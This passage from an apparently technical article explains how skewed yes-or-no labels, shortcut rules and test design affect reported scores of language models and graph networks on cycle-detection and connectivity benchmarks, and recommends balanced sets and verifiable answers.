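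Reporting both recalls serves either purpose, because readers can use them to calculate accuracy for any mix of graphs with and without cycles. PaLM 62B's recall was 91.7% on graphs with a cycle and 7.0% on graphs without one. When 82% of graphs have a cycle, these recalls give an accuracy of 76.5%, close to the 76.3% measured on the Erdős–Rényi graphs. If only 10% of the graphs had a cycle, accuracy would be about 15%. This assumes that recall stays the same on the new graphs, which may not hold if they are much larger or sparser.

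### What to report

Replies without a readable answer need a separate column in the confusion table. If researchers leave these replies out, recall covers only the questions the model answered. If they count these replies as wrong, as is usual, single-number measures can mislead. A model that never gives a readable answer has zero recall on both kinds of graph, so its J is −1. Normally, that value means a model distinguishes the graphs perfectly but always gives the wrong answer. With a third column, researchers can instead subtract the rate of "yes" on acyclic graphs from the rate on cyclic graphs, which gives 0 for a model with no readable answers.

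A paper that reports results on a yes-or-no graph task should therefore include:

- the number of test graphs with each true answer, counted on the test set itself;
- the number of "yes", "no" and unreadable replies for each true answer, separately for each model, prompt and encoding;
- recall for each answer and balanced accuracy, with 95% intervals that treat all replies about one graph as a group;
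- the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, in the same table as the models' accuracies;
- the difference between each model and that constant answer on the same questions, with an interval;
- a file with the graph, the true answer and the full reply for every question.

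## How is a balanced test set built, and what do models score on one?

A balanced test set has as many "yes" questions as "no" questions, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Researchers build one by discarding surplus questions, editing graphs to change the answers, sampling questions in matched pairs, or capping how often each answer appears. On balanced cycle questions from 2026, some small models still score exactly 50%, while OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra gets every question right.

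### Discarding the surplus

The simplest method is to generate more questions than needed, work out the answers, and discard questions with the more common answer until there are equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* describes using this method for the connectivity task in NLGraph, where a program picks two random nodes in a random graph and checks whether a path joins them. Discarding the excess guarantees a majority baseline of 50% without changing the remaining questions, but the "yes" and "no" graphs may still differ in other ways, such as size.

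OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with four solved examples in the prompt, scored 93.75% on the smallest connectivity graphs (5 to 10 nodes) and 76.61% on the largest (26 to 35). A model that ignored the text would score about 50%, so even the lower score shows that the answers depended on the text in some way.

Discarding questions to balance a test matters little when a program can generate more, but it can greatly shrink a test that already exists. If 84 of the 500 GraphQA test graphs are acyclic, as the scores suggest, only 84 of the 416 cyclic ones can stay, which leaves 168 questions. Tests about images shrink in the same way. *ReasonVQA* (2025) reports that balancing removed 26,100 questions, a third of the total, although the method only trims the most common answers and keeps their order of frequency. *PlantExpertVQA* (2025), which asks about plants, stops at 40% "yes" and 60% "no" in its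 most lopsided question types to keep more data. The same ratio would keep 210 GraphQA questions instead of 168, but a model that always gave the more common answer would then score 60%.

### Adding edges to acyclic graphs

For NLGraph's cycle task, the researchers instead generated random graphs, kept the ones without cycles as the "no" half, and added random edges to these graphs to make the "yes" half. In the five-node example from the start, the line from 0 to 4 would be a "no" graph, and adding the edge 1–3 would turn it into a "yes" graph. If a graph has several separate pieces, however, a new edge may join two of them without creating a cycle, so the program has to check for one and perhaps add another edge.

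If each acyclic graph produces one cyclic partner, this method guarantees equal halves with the same node counts in both. It also discards every graph that already had a cycle, including nearly all the dense ones, so the test covers almost only sparse graphs. Each cyclic graph has more edges than its partner, so edge count is a clue to the label.

Scores on this task fall quickly as the graphs grow. With chain-of-thought examples, text-davinci-003 scored 84.67% on the easy questions, 63.33% on the medium ones and 53.25% on the hard ones. With 400 hard questions, the margin of error is about five points, so the last score is statistically no better than the 50% a constant answer would get.

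### Sampling in matched pairs

Wold, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models*, wanted to rule out other shortcuts besides always giving the same answer. Their questions are about a fictitious university, stored as a graph whose edges have types such as "teaches" and "takes course". The question "Does s teach a course that has a student named e?" asks whether a particular chain of two edges leads from s to e. Their program makes one "yes" question and one "no" question as follows.

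1. It picks two pairs of nodes of matching types, for example two professors and two students.
2. It lists every chain of the chosen length that connects the first pair, and every chain that connects the second.
3. It checks that each pair has at least one chain that the other lacks, and starts again if not.
4. It picks a chain that only the first pair has and asks about that chain for both pairs.

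The answer to each wording is therefore "yes" as often as "no", so a model that reads only the question scores 50%. The third step makes the sampling symmetric. Without it, the "no" pairs might be the ones with few connections. Wold and colleagues also shuffle the node names, because the program that generated the university made Professor1 more likely to have written Paper1 than Paper5.

They then tested whether the balancing had worked, which few researchers do. A network given the graph but not the question scored between 48.9% and 49.8% on chains of two, three and four edges. The best models given both scored 98.2%, 84.9% and 69.3%, so the questions were answerable but became much harder as the chains got longer.

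In directed graphs, reversing the question is an even simpler way to make pairs. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) takes nodes u and v with a route from u to v and uses the reverse question, from v to u, as a negative. The test also includes disconnected pairs, whose answer is "no" in both directions, so reversal alone does not balance the whole test.

The cycle check has no pair of nodes to swap. The nearest equivalent would be a pair of graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges, only one of which has a cycle. For example, a line of five nodes has four edges and no cycle, while a triangle plus a separate edge also has five nodes and four edges but contains a cycle.

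### Capping every answer

*Less is More*, the IBM study from 2025, balances its data because of GraphQA. It cites the 82% of cycle questions with the answer "yes" and notes that earlier papers do not make the random baseline clear. (That criticism is a little harsh on Perozzi and colleagues, whose soft prompt serves as such a baseline.) The IBM researchers set a limit on the share of questions with any one answer:

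| Task | Most common answer may make up |
|---|---|
| Edge existence, cycle check, two reachability tasks | 50% |
| Node degree | 15% |
| Node count | 10% |
| Edge count | 5% |

A program generates a graph and a question, computes the answer, and discards the question if that answer has already reached its limit. For shortest paths, at most 15% of the questions can have the same path length. When there are only two possible answers, a 50% limit makes them equally common. A limit on numerical answers doesn't make them all equally common, but it guarantees that a model that always gives the same answer can't score above the limit. Similar limits apply to both the training and test data.

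The limits also changed which graphs entered the data. For example, the answer to the degree question is nearly always 1 in a path graph, so path graphs soon stopped qualifying for that task. The paper reports that scale-free graphs make up nearly 60% of the training data. But the counts in its table add up to 17,624 graphs, while the training set has 12,000 examples, so the true share may be closer to 40%. Either figure is far above the one seventh that seven equally common generators would produce.

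In this study's cycle task, unlike GraphQA's, all the graphs are directed and the question is whether a cycle passes through one named node. In a graph with edges 0→1, 0→2, 1→3, 2→1, 2→4 and 4→0, the answer for node 4 is "yes", because the route 4→0→2→4 returns to it. The answer for node 1 is "no", even though the graph contains a cycle, because the only route from node 1 leads to 3 and stops. Asking about a named node makes balancing easier, because the same graph can supply questions with both answers.

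### From 34.8% to 99.4%

The IBM researchers trained Phi-4-Mini, a Microsoft language model with about 4 billion parameters, on four tasks: counting nodes, finding a node's degree, and deciding whether one node can be reached from another with each of two standard search methods. Each task had 3,000 examples with worked reasoning. They compared four training methods. LoRA adds small sets of trainable weights to the language model. P-tuning trains a soft prompt that the model receives along with the graph's text. The other two use graph tokens, as GraphToken does, one with the list of edges as text and one without it.

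They then tested the models on 500 questions about cycles, a task not included in the training. In a second round, they trained the models on 30 cycle examples mixed with 30 examples from each of three other new tasks.

| Method | Four earlier tasks only | New examples only | Earlier tasks, then new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 34.8 | 78.0 | 99.4 |
| P-tuning | 38.4 | 48.4 | 43.6 |
| Graph tokens | 35.4 | 49.2 | 69.4 |
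| Graph tokens and text | 38.8 | 28.8 | 78.4 |

With three solved examples in the prompt, the untrained model answered 263 of 500 questions correctly (52.6%). Giving the same answer every time would get 250 correct, and the difference is too small to tell the two apart.

All four scores in the first column are well below the 50% that a model would get by always giving the same answer. The researchers explain that the models tended to carry out the search correctly but did not stop when they got back to the starting node. They often kept writing out steps and never gave an answer, which counts as wrong. If the LoRA model's answers were at least as accurate as guesses, at least three in ten of its replies had no answer. The failure to stop should mainly affect questions whose answer is "yes", because the search returns to the start only in those. But the LoRA model got 174 questions right,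 fewer than the 250 whose answer is "no", so it must have failed on some of those as well.

This explanation fits the jump to 99.4%. A model that could already search a graph needed only to learn when to stop, and 30 examples were apparently enough. The same examples without the earlier training gave 78.0%, so the earlier training cut the errors from 110 to 3. But the benefit depended on the method. P-tuning scored slightly lower with the earlier training than without it, and below 50% in both cases.

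The 78.0% score is informative because the test is balanced. On GraphQA's cycle check, a model that always answers "yes" would score higher than that.

### Balancing within each size

If only the total numbers of cyclic and acyclic graphs are balanced, a model can still use graph size as a clue, because most of the acyclic graphs are small. The following table applies the earlier estimates for GraphQA's generator to a hypothetical test set of 500 randomly chosen graphs of each kind.

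| Nodes | Without a cycle | With a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 305 | 165 |
| 11 to 20 | 195 | 335 |

A model that answers "no" for graphs with up to ten nodes and "yes" for larger ones gets 305 + 335 = 640 questions right, or 64%, without using the edges. Node count is a stronger clue at the extremes. About 78% of the five-node graphs in this sample are acyclic, compared with about 28% of the twenty-node graphs.

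The type of graph can also reveal the answer. The *GraphOmni* benchmark (Xu, Jian and colleagues, 2025) uses seven graph generators but omits one, which produces only acyclic graphs, from its cycle task. However, it keeps Barabási–Albert graphs, which should all contain a cycle under its settings because each new node links to at least two earlier ones.

The remedy is to set a quota for each combination of size, generator and answer:

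1. Choose the sizes, the generators and the number of questions for each combination, for example 16 "yes" and 16 "no" for every size.
2. Draw a graph and find its answer with an exact method, such as the strike-out check.
3. Discard the graph if its quota is full or if the test already contains it.
4. Repeat until every quota is full.
5. Leave out any generator that can produce only one answer, or report its results separately.
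6. Publish the final counts for each combination.

With one generator and sixteen sizes, this gives 512 questions. Generating them with GraphQA's Erdős–Rényi method would take roughly 2,100 draws, most of them for the largest graphs, of which only about 7% are acyclic. A computer can do that in seconds. The check for repeats matters most for the smallest graphs, because more than a fifth of the acyclic five-node graphs the program draws have no edges and are therefore identical.

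On the finished test, a rule that uses only size and generator scores 50%. Other features, such as the number of edges, can still differ between the halves.

### Training data needs balancing too

Training on skewed labels can lead a model to give the same answer every time, and the penalty formula given earlier shows how strong the incentive is. A model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probabilities has an average penalty of 0.69. If 83% of the training answers are "yes", learning that proportion lowers the penalty to 0.46, a third of the way to zero. If the answers are balanced, learning the proportion doesn't lower the penalty.

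Balanced answers do not ensure that a model learns a general method. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained small transformers to say which nodes of a graph are connected, using random graphs with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but scored nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains, or of two separate groups with every possible edge inside each. A single wrong pair of nodes made the whole graph count as wrong, but larger models did no better. The paper attributes the failure to rules of thumb that fit only the training graphs. Anyone who balances a test set by capping how often each answer appears should therefore also check which kinds of graphs remain, as the surplus of scale-free graphs in the IBM data shows.

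A model trained on equal halves will give probabilities suited to data in which half of all graphs have cycles. If the model is used on data with a different share, π, a user can correct for this by multiplying the model's odds of "yes" by π/(1 − π). For example, a probability of 40% means odds of 0.67. When 82% of graphs have cycles, the corrected odds are 0.67 × 4.56 ≈ 3.0, or a probability of 75%, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

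### Does balancing distort the test?

A balanced test does not measure how often a model will be right on naturally occurring graphs. Xu, Jian and colleagues examined two collections of real graphs, one of social interactions and one of molecules, and found that nearly all the graphs contained a cycle. Someone who works with such graphs could reasonably object that a test split equally between graphs with and without cycles gives far too much weight to the rare graphs without them.

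A test with the natural mix of graphs with and without cycles would barely measure whether a model can detect cycles. If nearly all of the real graphs have one, always answering "yes" scores close to 100%. On those graphs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored between 71.8% and 80.5%, depending on graph size, and OpenAI's o4-mini between 89.7% and 94.5%. Both would apparently score lower than a model that always answered "yes". Xu, Jian and colleagues write that cycle scores were uniformly higher on the real graphs than on the synthetic ones, but 14 of the 18 scores in their table are lower. They kept synthetic graphs as the default, partly because real graphs alone would make some tasks too easy.

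Users who care about the natural mix can still calculate their expected accuracy from the two recalls, as described earlier, so the objection doesn't justify leaving the test skewed.

### Reweighting the questions that exist

Researchers can also keep a skewed test and change how much each question counts. If n questions include n₁ with a given answer, each of those gets the weight

n/(2n₁).

On a GraphQA test with 416 cyclic and 84 acyclic graphs, each cyclic graph gets a weight of 0.60 and each acyclic graph a weight of 2.98. The two classes then have the same total weight, so the weighted accuracy equals the balanced accuracy. Reweighting needs no new model replies and discards no questions, but it adds no information about the acyclic graphs. For a model that correctly classifies 90% of each kind, the 95% margins of error are as follows.

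| Test | Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions, reweighted | 500 | 3.5 points |
| Surplus discarded | 168 | 4.5 points |
| New balanced set | 500 | 2.6 points |

The reweighted test is about as precise as a new balanced test with 280 questions. It is the better choice when the replies already exist, when the model is no longer available, or when new questions would be expensive because people have to write them. Reweighting requires the model's reply to each question, or at least a separate score for each label, and many papers publish neither.

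For a graph task with a working generator, a new balanced set is usually better than reweighting or discarding questions from an existing one. It gives a more precise accuracy estimate for the same number of questions, needs no adjustment, and can be balanced within each graph size. Reweighting within each size is difficult because some sizes have very few graphs with one of the labels. A 500-question GraphQA test has about 31 graphs with twenty nodes, of which perhaps two are acyclic. Those two would have to represent half of all twenty-node graphs, and about one such test in ten would contain no acyclic graphs of that size. Discarding questions makes sense mainly when running the model on all of them would cost too much.

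### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks differ widely in what they state about the mix of answers. *GraphOmni* gives a baseline for each task. For connectivity it is between 66% and 71%, which appears to be the score for always answering "yes". For the cycle task it is 50%, but the paper describes this as the score for random guessing, which would be 50% for any mix. The models' scores suggest that the cycle task has a nearly even split of "yes" and "no" answers, since two of the weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, scored between 51% and 56% at every size. On the same questions, o4-mini scored between 95.6% and 98.0%.

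*GraphInfer-Bench* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) limits each of its 30 sets to 1,400 questions and describes them as balanced on the correct label. It is less clear what balance means for some of the tasks, which ask a model to pick out a node or sort nodes into groups. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) charts how its 202 tasks are spread over graph sizes and levels of complexity, but not how the answers are spread. Xu, Wang and colleagues introduce GT Bench, which has more than 100,000 examples, by listing controls on the size, density and type of graph, but none on the answers.

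Another solution is to avoid yes-or-no questions. All nine of Zhang and colleagues' tasks ask for a number or a node, such as the length of the longest shortest path in a graph. Always giving the same answer can still score fairly well if one number is common, as on GraphQA's shortest-path task.

*GraphDecisionBench* (Yang, Zhang and Zhao, October 2026) gives the clearest description of balancing. It takes pieces of 8 to 12 nodes from four real networks and balances the "yes" and "no" answers while controlling for network and size. Each yes-or-no task has 80 questions. The paper mainly studies models such as Jev, which choose from a list of options instead of writing text, but it also tests ordinary language models.

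| Model | Cycle | Edge existence | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, with reasoning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 92.5 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| Jev | 87.5 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.5 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.0 | 78.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Laya | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

On a balanced yes-or-no test set, a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%. Qwen3.5-2B scored exactly 50.0% on all five yes-or-no tasks. Coin tosses would produce that result about once in 180,000 attempts, so the model was probably repeating one answer within each task. Qwen3.5-4B scored 80.0% on the cycle task but exactly 50.0% on connectivity, so a model can use the graph for one question and apparently ignore it for another.

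With only 80 questions, a score of 87.5% has a margin of error of about seven points. The test can distinguish GPT-6-Astra from Qwen3.5-2B, but it can't show whether GPT-5.4 without reasoning is better at finding cycles than Jev.

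## Which cheap rules still work when the labels are balanced?

Counting edges and looking for triangles both still work for cycle detection. Balancing the labels stops a constant answer from scoring well, but a rule that uses an easy feature of the graph can still score highly. On graphs from GraphQA's generator, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, counting edges would score about 97% and looking for triangles about 98%. To distinguish either rule from a real search for cycles, a tester needs graphs on which the rule and the search give different answers.

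### Counting edges

As shown earlier, a graph with at least as many edges as nodes must contain a cycle. A simple rule is to answer "yes" for such graphs and "no" for all others. This rule uses only the number of nodes and the number of edges, and ignores which nodes the edges join.

The rule is close to an exact test. Each edge either joined two pieces or closed a cycle, and a graph with n nodes, m edges and c pieces has had n − c joins, so the number of edges that closed a cycle is

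m − n + c.

The graph contains a cycle if this number is above zero. The edge rule leaves out c. The rule is always right for connected graphs, where c is 1. It fails only on graphs that have a cycle but also several pieces and few edges, such as a triangle with two separate nodes (three edges, five nodes).

GraphQA's Erdős–Rényi generator rarely produces such graphs. For a given number of nodes, every edge count is equally likely, so the rule's error rate is the upper limit on the acyclic share minus the true acyclic share. For five nodes, that is 45.45% − 41.02%, or 4.4%. The table gives the rule's accuracy. The figures for larger graphs are estimates based on the exact figures for smaller ones.

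| Nodes | GraphQA's mix of answers | Equal halves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 96.9% |
| 20 | about 96% | about 98% |
| All sizes from 5 to 20 | about 95% | about 97% |

Balancing the labels raises the rule's score, because all its errors are on cyclic graphs, which count for less in a balanced test. Per-class recall doesn't help detect the rule either, since it is 100% on acyclic graphs and about 95% on cyclic ones.

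A model could do better still by adjusting the threshold. For ten-node graphs, answering "yes" when there are at least eight edges is right 97.3% of the time on GraphQA's mix. A model trained on thousands of examples could plausibly learn such a threshold for each graph size.

Edge counts also help on NLGraph's balanced cycle task, because the program made the "yes" graphs by adding edges to acyclic ones. A connected acyclic graph with n nodes has n − 1 edges, so adding one brings the total to n, and the edge rule classifies both graphs correctly. An acyclic graph with ten nodes in four components has six edges, and adding one makes seven. The rule then gives "no" for both graphs, but a lower threshold could still separate many of the pairs. Each added edge also makes the question longer, so text length is a clue too.

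### Looking for triangles

A cycle of three nodes is the easiest kind to find, and GraphQA's cyclic graphs nearly always contain one. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* reports that only 3.2% of 1,000 cycle-check instances had a shortest cycle longer than three nodes.

As worded, the 3.2% could be a share of all 1,000 instances or only of those with a cycle, but this makes little difference here. A rule that answers "yes" if there is a triangle and "no" otherwise would score 96.8% on GraphQA's mix of labels in the first case and about 97.3% in the second. With balanced labels, it would score about 98% in both cases. An exact count shows that a similar share of the generator's five-node graphs, 3.7%, have a cycle but no triangle.

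The paper concludes that the cycle check on these graphs is "inherently local", and uses this to explain why the MPNN got every GraphQA test question right after training on 100,000 examples. In a graph neural network, information travels one edge per layer, so a network with few layers can't follow a long cycle all the way around. For the hardest graphs, the number of layers times the size of each message must grow roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. But a small network can detect a triangle, because that only requires comparing the neighbour lists of two adjacent nodes.

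Checking for a cycle is harder when it requires searching for a route between two nodes. If you add an edge between two nonadjacent nodes in an acyclic graph, the new graph has a cycle exactly when a route of any length already joined them. A model that could check any graph for cycles could therefore also tell whether a route joins any two nodes in an acyclic graph, and the paper uses a construction of this kind to show that the cycle check is hard in general. GraphQA's random graphs almost never require such a search.

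### What a score of 98% leaves open

Trained models score about as well as these rules. The table compares the two on GraphQA's original mix, assuming that 416 of the 500 test graphs contain a cycle. The figures for the edge and triangle rules are estimates.

| Rule or model | Accuracy | Mistakes in 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 83.2% | 84 |
| Edge rule | about 95% | about 23 |
| GraphToken | 95.6% | 22 |
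| Triangle rule | about 97% | 13 to 16 |
| Small transformer, 1,000 examples | 97.1% | 14 or 15 |
| Small transformer, 100,000 examples | 98.0% | 10 |
| Fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters | 98.0% | 10 |

GraphToken makes almost as many mistakes as the edge rule, but the totals don't show whether it makes the same ones. It might count edges, or it might search for cycles and get 22 unrelated graphs wrong. Doing slightly better than both rules doesn't show that a model searches for cycles either, because it could combine the rules. On five-node graphs, answering "yes" whenever either rule does would be right 99.4% of the time. The only graph this would miss is a ring of four nodes with the fifth unconnected.

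Adding more random questions is a slow way to distinguish the edge rule from a real search, because both give the same correct answer on about 19 in 20 of them. A few chosen twelve-node graphs are more informative.

| Graph | Right answer | Edge rule | Triangle rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle and nine separate nodes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ring of twelve nodes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ring of six and six separate nodes | Yes | No | No |
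| Line of twelve nodes | No | No | No |

A "yes" from either rule is always correct, so neither rule fails on acyclic graphs. Exposing their errors requires graphs with long cycles and few edges, which random generation seldom produces.

Other tasks also have simple rules. In the cycle task of *Less is More*, edges are directed and the question is whether one named node lies on a cycle. A node with no incoming edges or no outgoing edges can't lie on a cycle, so a model could answer "no" for any such node by checking only that node's edges.

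### Chains and cliques

In NLGraph's connectivity task, a model must decide whether a route joins two nodes. A node with many edges appears often in the text and is also more likely to be connected to any other node, so a model could count mentions instead of looking for a route. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* tests for this shortcut with two special sets of 120 questions in which counting mentions leads to the wrong answer.

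In the chain set, each graph consists of several separate lines of nodes, and the question is about the two ends of one line, which are connected even though each has only one edge. In the clique set, each graph consists of separate, densely linked groups, and the question is about two nodes from different groups, which are not connected even though each has many edges. These are the results for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, where the last column shows the result of a vote among five chain-of-thought replies.

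| Questions | Right answer | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought | "Step by step" | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Mixed | 74.67 | 83.33 | 85.33 | 66.00 | 82.67 |
| Chain | Always "yes" | 51.67 | 45.00 | 40.83 | 92.50 | 44.17 |
| Clique | Always "no" | 60.83 | 73.33 | 85.00 | 52.50 | 83.33 |
| Average of chain and clique | | 56.3 | 59.2 | 62.9 | 72.5 | 63.8 |

The paper reports a drop of more than 40% "across various settings" and concludes that the model relies on spurious correlations. Measured in percentage points, only one of the ten results fell by more than 40 (chain-of-thought prompting on chains, by 44.5), and another rose by 26.5.

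Every question in a special set has the same right answer, so the average of the two sets' scores is a balanced accuracy. This average is above 50% with every prompt, whereas a model that only counted mentions would get every question in both sets wrong. If all the replies were a readable "yes" or "no", text-davinci-003 said "yes" more often for chains than for cliques, the reverse of what counting mentions would produce.

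The drop is real, but counting mentions can't fully explain it. With chain-of-thought prompting, the score on cliques was practically the same as on general questions. The score fell on chains, which have fewer edges at their ends than ordinary graphs and longer routes between those ends. The model may simply have failed to follow the long routes.

### Why training can favour a cheap rule

The small transformers in the 2025 paper *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* were almost perfect on random graphs but failed on pairs of chains and pairs of cliques. They failed because they relied on a rule of thumb based on node degree, which treats two nodes as connected if both have many edges.

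The researchers explain this with a simplified transformer whose input is a table A, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge (and along the diagonal). Multiplying A by itself k times gives a table that is above zero wherever a route of at most k edges joins two nodes. Each layer in effect multiplies three copies of its current table together, which triples the length of the routes it covers. Starting from single edges, one layer reaches routes of 3 edges, two layers reach 9, and L layers reach

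3ᴸ.

The paper calls this limit the model's capacity and proves that it is exact for models without negative weights. Such a model can handle every graph in which no shortest route between two nodes is longer than its capacity, but whatever its weights, it fails on some graph where a shortest route is one edge longer than that.

The paper then splits the weights into two parts. One part combines information only along edges and so carries out the multiplication. The other adds up information from all nodes regardless of the edges, and what it produces is essentially a product of the two nodes' degrees. During training these parts compete. Early on, both grow, because both help with the easy pairs. After that, the graphs in the training data decide the outcome:

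- If two nodes are connected by a route that is too long for the model, the multiplying part gives no sign of a connection. Only the degree part can raise the score for "yes", so training strengthens it.
- If two nodes lie in separate pieces, the degree part wrongly raises the score for "yes", so training weakens it.

Training on graphs beyond the model's capacity therefore leads it to count degrees. The remedy is to leave those graphs out of the training data. When the researchers trained a one-layer model only on graphs within its capacity, the multiplying part came to make up nearly all of the weights. This also worked for ordinary two-layer transformers. After training only on graphs where the shortest route between any two connected nodes had at most nine edges, they could handle the chains and cliques they had failed on before.

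Including a small share of graphs beyond the models' capacity in training did no harm, but leaving out too many graphs hurt performance. Models that never saw routes at the limit of their capacity failed on longer chains.

Balancing the number of connected and unconnected pairs would not prevent this, because it depends on the length of the routes. The two chains of ten nodes have routes of at most nine edges, which two layers can just reach. The evidence comes from small models trained only on tables of edges, so it doesn't show that a large language model uses node degree. It does show that a model can settle on a shortcut even when it has the capacity to carry out the correct method.

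### One large cycle or two smaller ones

Rings remove most of the easy clues. A graph with one ring of 20 nodes and a graph with two rings of 10 both have 20 nodes and 20 edges. In both, every node has exactly two edges and there are no triangles. Any two nodes are connected in the single ring, but in the other graph they are connected only if they lie on the same ring. The only way to find out whether a route joins two particular nodes is to follow the edges.

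*Less is More* includes such a test, with directed rings of 20 to 120 nodes in total. Answering each question takes half as many search steps as there are nodes, or 35 on average. In the training data, three quarters of the searches took about 20 steps or fewer. The IBM researchers compared the same four training methods as in their cycle experiments, using questions about depth-first and breadth-first search, the two standard ways of exploring a graph.

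| Method | Ordinary graphs, depth-first | Rings, depth-first | Rings, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 98.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| P-tuning | 97.8 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Graph tokens | 95.8 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Graph tokens and text | 97.8 | 86.7 | 79.1 |

On ordinary graphs the four methods are within three points of each other, but on rings they are up to 30 points apart, a difference the ordinary test did not show. The LoRA model also did well on single and double rings with 200 nodes in total, twice the largest size in its training data, but its accuracy eventually fell towards chance on larger ones.

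A side experiment gave an even clearer result. The researchers trained a LoRA model to answer directly, without writing out the search. With balanced answers in both tests, it scored 96% and 95% on ordinary graphs for the two kinds of search, and 48% on rings for both. The model must have relied on a feature that correlates with reachability in ordinary graphs but is absent from rings, and its scores on ordinary graphs did not reveal this. The version that wrote out its steps scored 99% on rings.

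The IBM researchers also tested whether models rely on a subtler clue, the length of the search. In their training data, searches that ended in "no" tended to be short, because the starting node led to only a few others. A model could learn that a long search usually ends in "yes". So they built a test with many long searches that never find their target. LoRA stayed above 99%, while the other methods lost between 9 and 20 points on depth-first search.

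| Method | Usual searches | Longer searches |
|---|---|---|
| P-tuning | 97.8 | 83.0 |
| Graph tokens | 95.8 | 87.0 |
| Graph tokens and text | 97.8 | 77.8 |

The researchers call the short "no" searches a likely explanation. But the test graphs also had up to 7,773 edges, compared with at most 500 in training, and a longer search gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Comparing long searches that end in "yes" with equally long ones that end in "no" would separate these causes.

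Rings need a small change to work for the cycle check, because one ring and two rings both contain a cycle. In a suitable pair, one graph is a line of twelve nodes and the other is a ring of six with a separate line of six. Each graph has 12 nodes and 11 edges, and in each, ten nodes have two edges and two have one. The edge rule and the triangle rule give "no" for both graphs, so each rule scores 50%. The graphs still differ in their number of pieces, but this is unavoidable. By the formula m − n + c, if two graphs have the same numbers of nodes and edges but only one has a cycle, they must have different numbers of pieces. Counting the pieces requires following the edges, so it is a fair way to solve the problem. The tester should also shuffle the node names and the order of the edges, or the text may reveal where the ring closes.

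### Newer models and direct links

Models from 2025 also use shortcut rules. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of statements that pairs of variables are equal and asked whether two of the variables must be equal. This is the connectivity question, with variables as nodes and statements as edges. They used random graphs with up to 144 nodes.

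DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode made errors on about 4% of pairs that share an edge, 58% of pairs two steps apart and 85% of pairs three steps apart. Zheng and colleagues describe the last figure as near-random, but guessing would be wrong only half the time. The right answer for all these pairs is "yes", so the model answered "no" to most pairs two or three steps apart. It looks like the model followed a rule of answering "yes" if the list of edges contains the pair itself and usually "no" otherwise.

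The model's worst scores fit this rule too. With 144 nodes, the error rate peaked at over 90%, near the edge probability at which a random graph becomes connected, about 0.035. At that density, nearly all pairs are connected but only about 3.5% share an edge, so the rule would be wrong for more than nine pairs in ten. On much sparser graphs, where few pairs are connected, it would be right almost every time. Zheng and colleagues drew the pairs at random, so the mix of answers changes with the density. Calling the task a graph problem lowered the error rate, while stating the rules of equality or adding solved examples made little difference.

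Reasoning removed most of the problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode and GPT-5-mini had error rates of about 1% at the densities where they did worst. DeepSeek-R1's error rate grew with distance, from 0.04% at three steps to 0.78% at seven, as one would expect if a model follows the route and occasionally makes a mistake.

### Asking for the cycle itself

A tester can require the model to list the nodes of a cycle instead of just answering "yes". A short program can then check that the list has at least three different nodes, that each node shares an edge with the next, and that the last shares one with the first. Always answering "yes" fails this check, and so does counting edges, which can prove that a cycle exists without finding one. Replies with invented edges, like those GPT-3.5-turbo gave on NLGraph, also fail.

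Triangle spotting passes, however, because a triangle is a cycle. Guessing also works surprisingly often on GraphQA's graphs. Three arbitrary nodes form a triangle with probability p³, and with p spread evenly between 0 and 1 the average is

∫₀¹ p³ dp = 1/4.

A model that always named the first three nodes would list a valid cycle for about 30% of the cyclic graphs. Using graphs with exactly one long cycle solves both problems, because only one set of nodes is then correct.

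The model must also prove each "no" answer, or it can still guess on half of a balanced test. It can do this with the strike-out check from the beginning, by listing all the nodes in an order that leaves each with at most one remaining edge when it is removed. For a line from 0 to 4, the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 works. No such order exists for a graph with a cycle, because the first node removed from the cycle would still have two edges. This proof is also easy to produce for very sparse graphs. About two thirds of the generator's acyclic five-node graphs have at most two edges, and listing their nodes from fewest edges to most always gives a valid proof.

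NLGraph already has a task of this kind for directed graphs, called topological sorting. The model must list the nodes in an order where every edge points forwards, which is possible only if the graph has no directed cycle, and a program checks its answer. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini solved 20.0% of these problems in NLGraph but all of the topological sorting problems in GraphWiz's test. A gap that large is probably due to how the answers were marked as much as to the model, and Hu and colleagues complain that benchmarks lack a common answer format.

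Results on Hamilton paths give a better idea of how much the form of the question matters. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0% on GraphWiz's questions, which only ask whether a path exists, and 22.4% on NLGraph's, which require the path itself. NLGraph's graphs have at most 20 nodes and GraphWiz's have up to 50, so larger graphs can't account for the lower score.

A correct cycle or removal order proves that the answer is right for that graph, but it doesn't show how the model found the answer or whether the same method would work on a longer ring. A model may also give the right answer but make a mistake in the proof, so reporting separate scores for the answer and the proof is useful.

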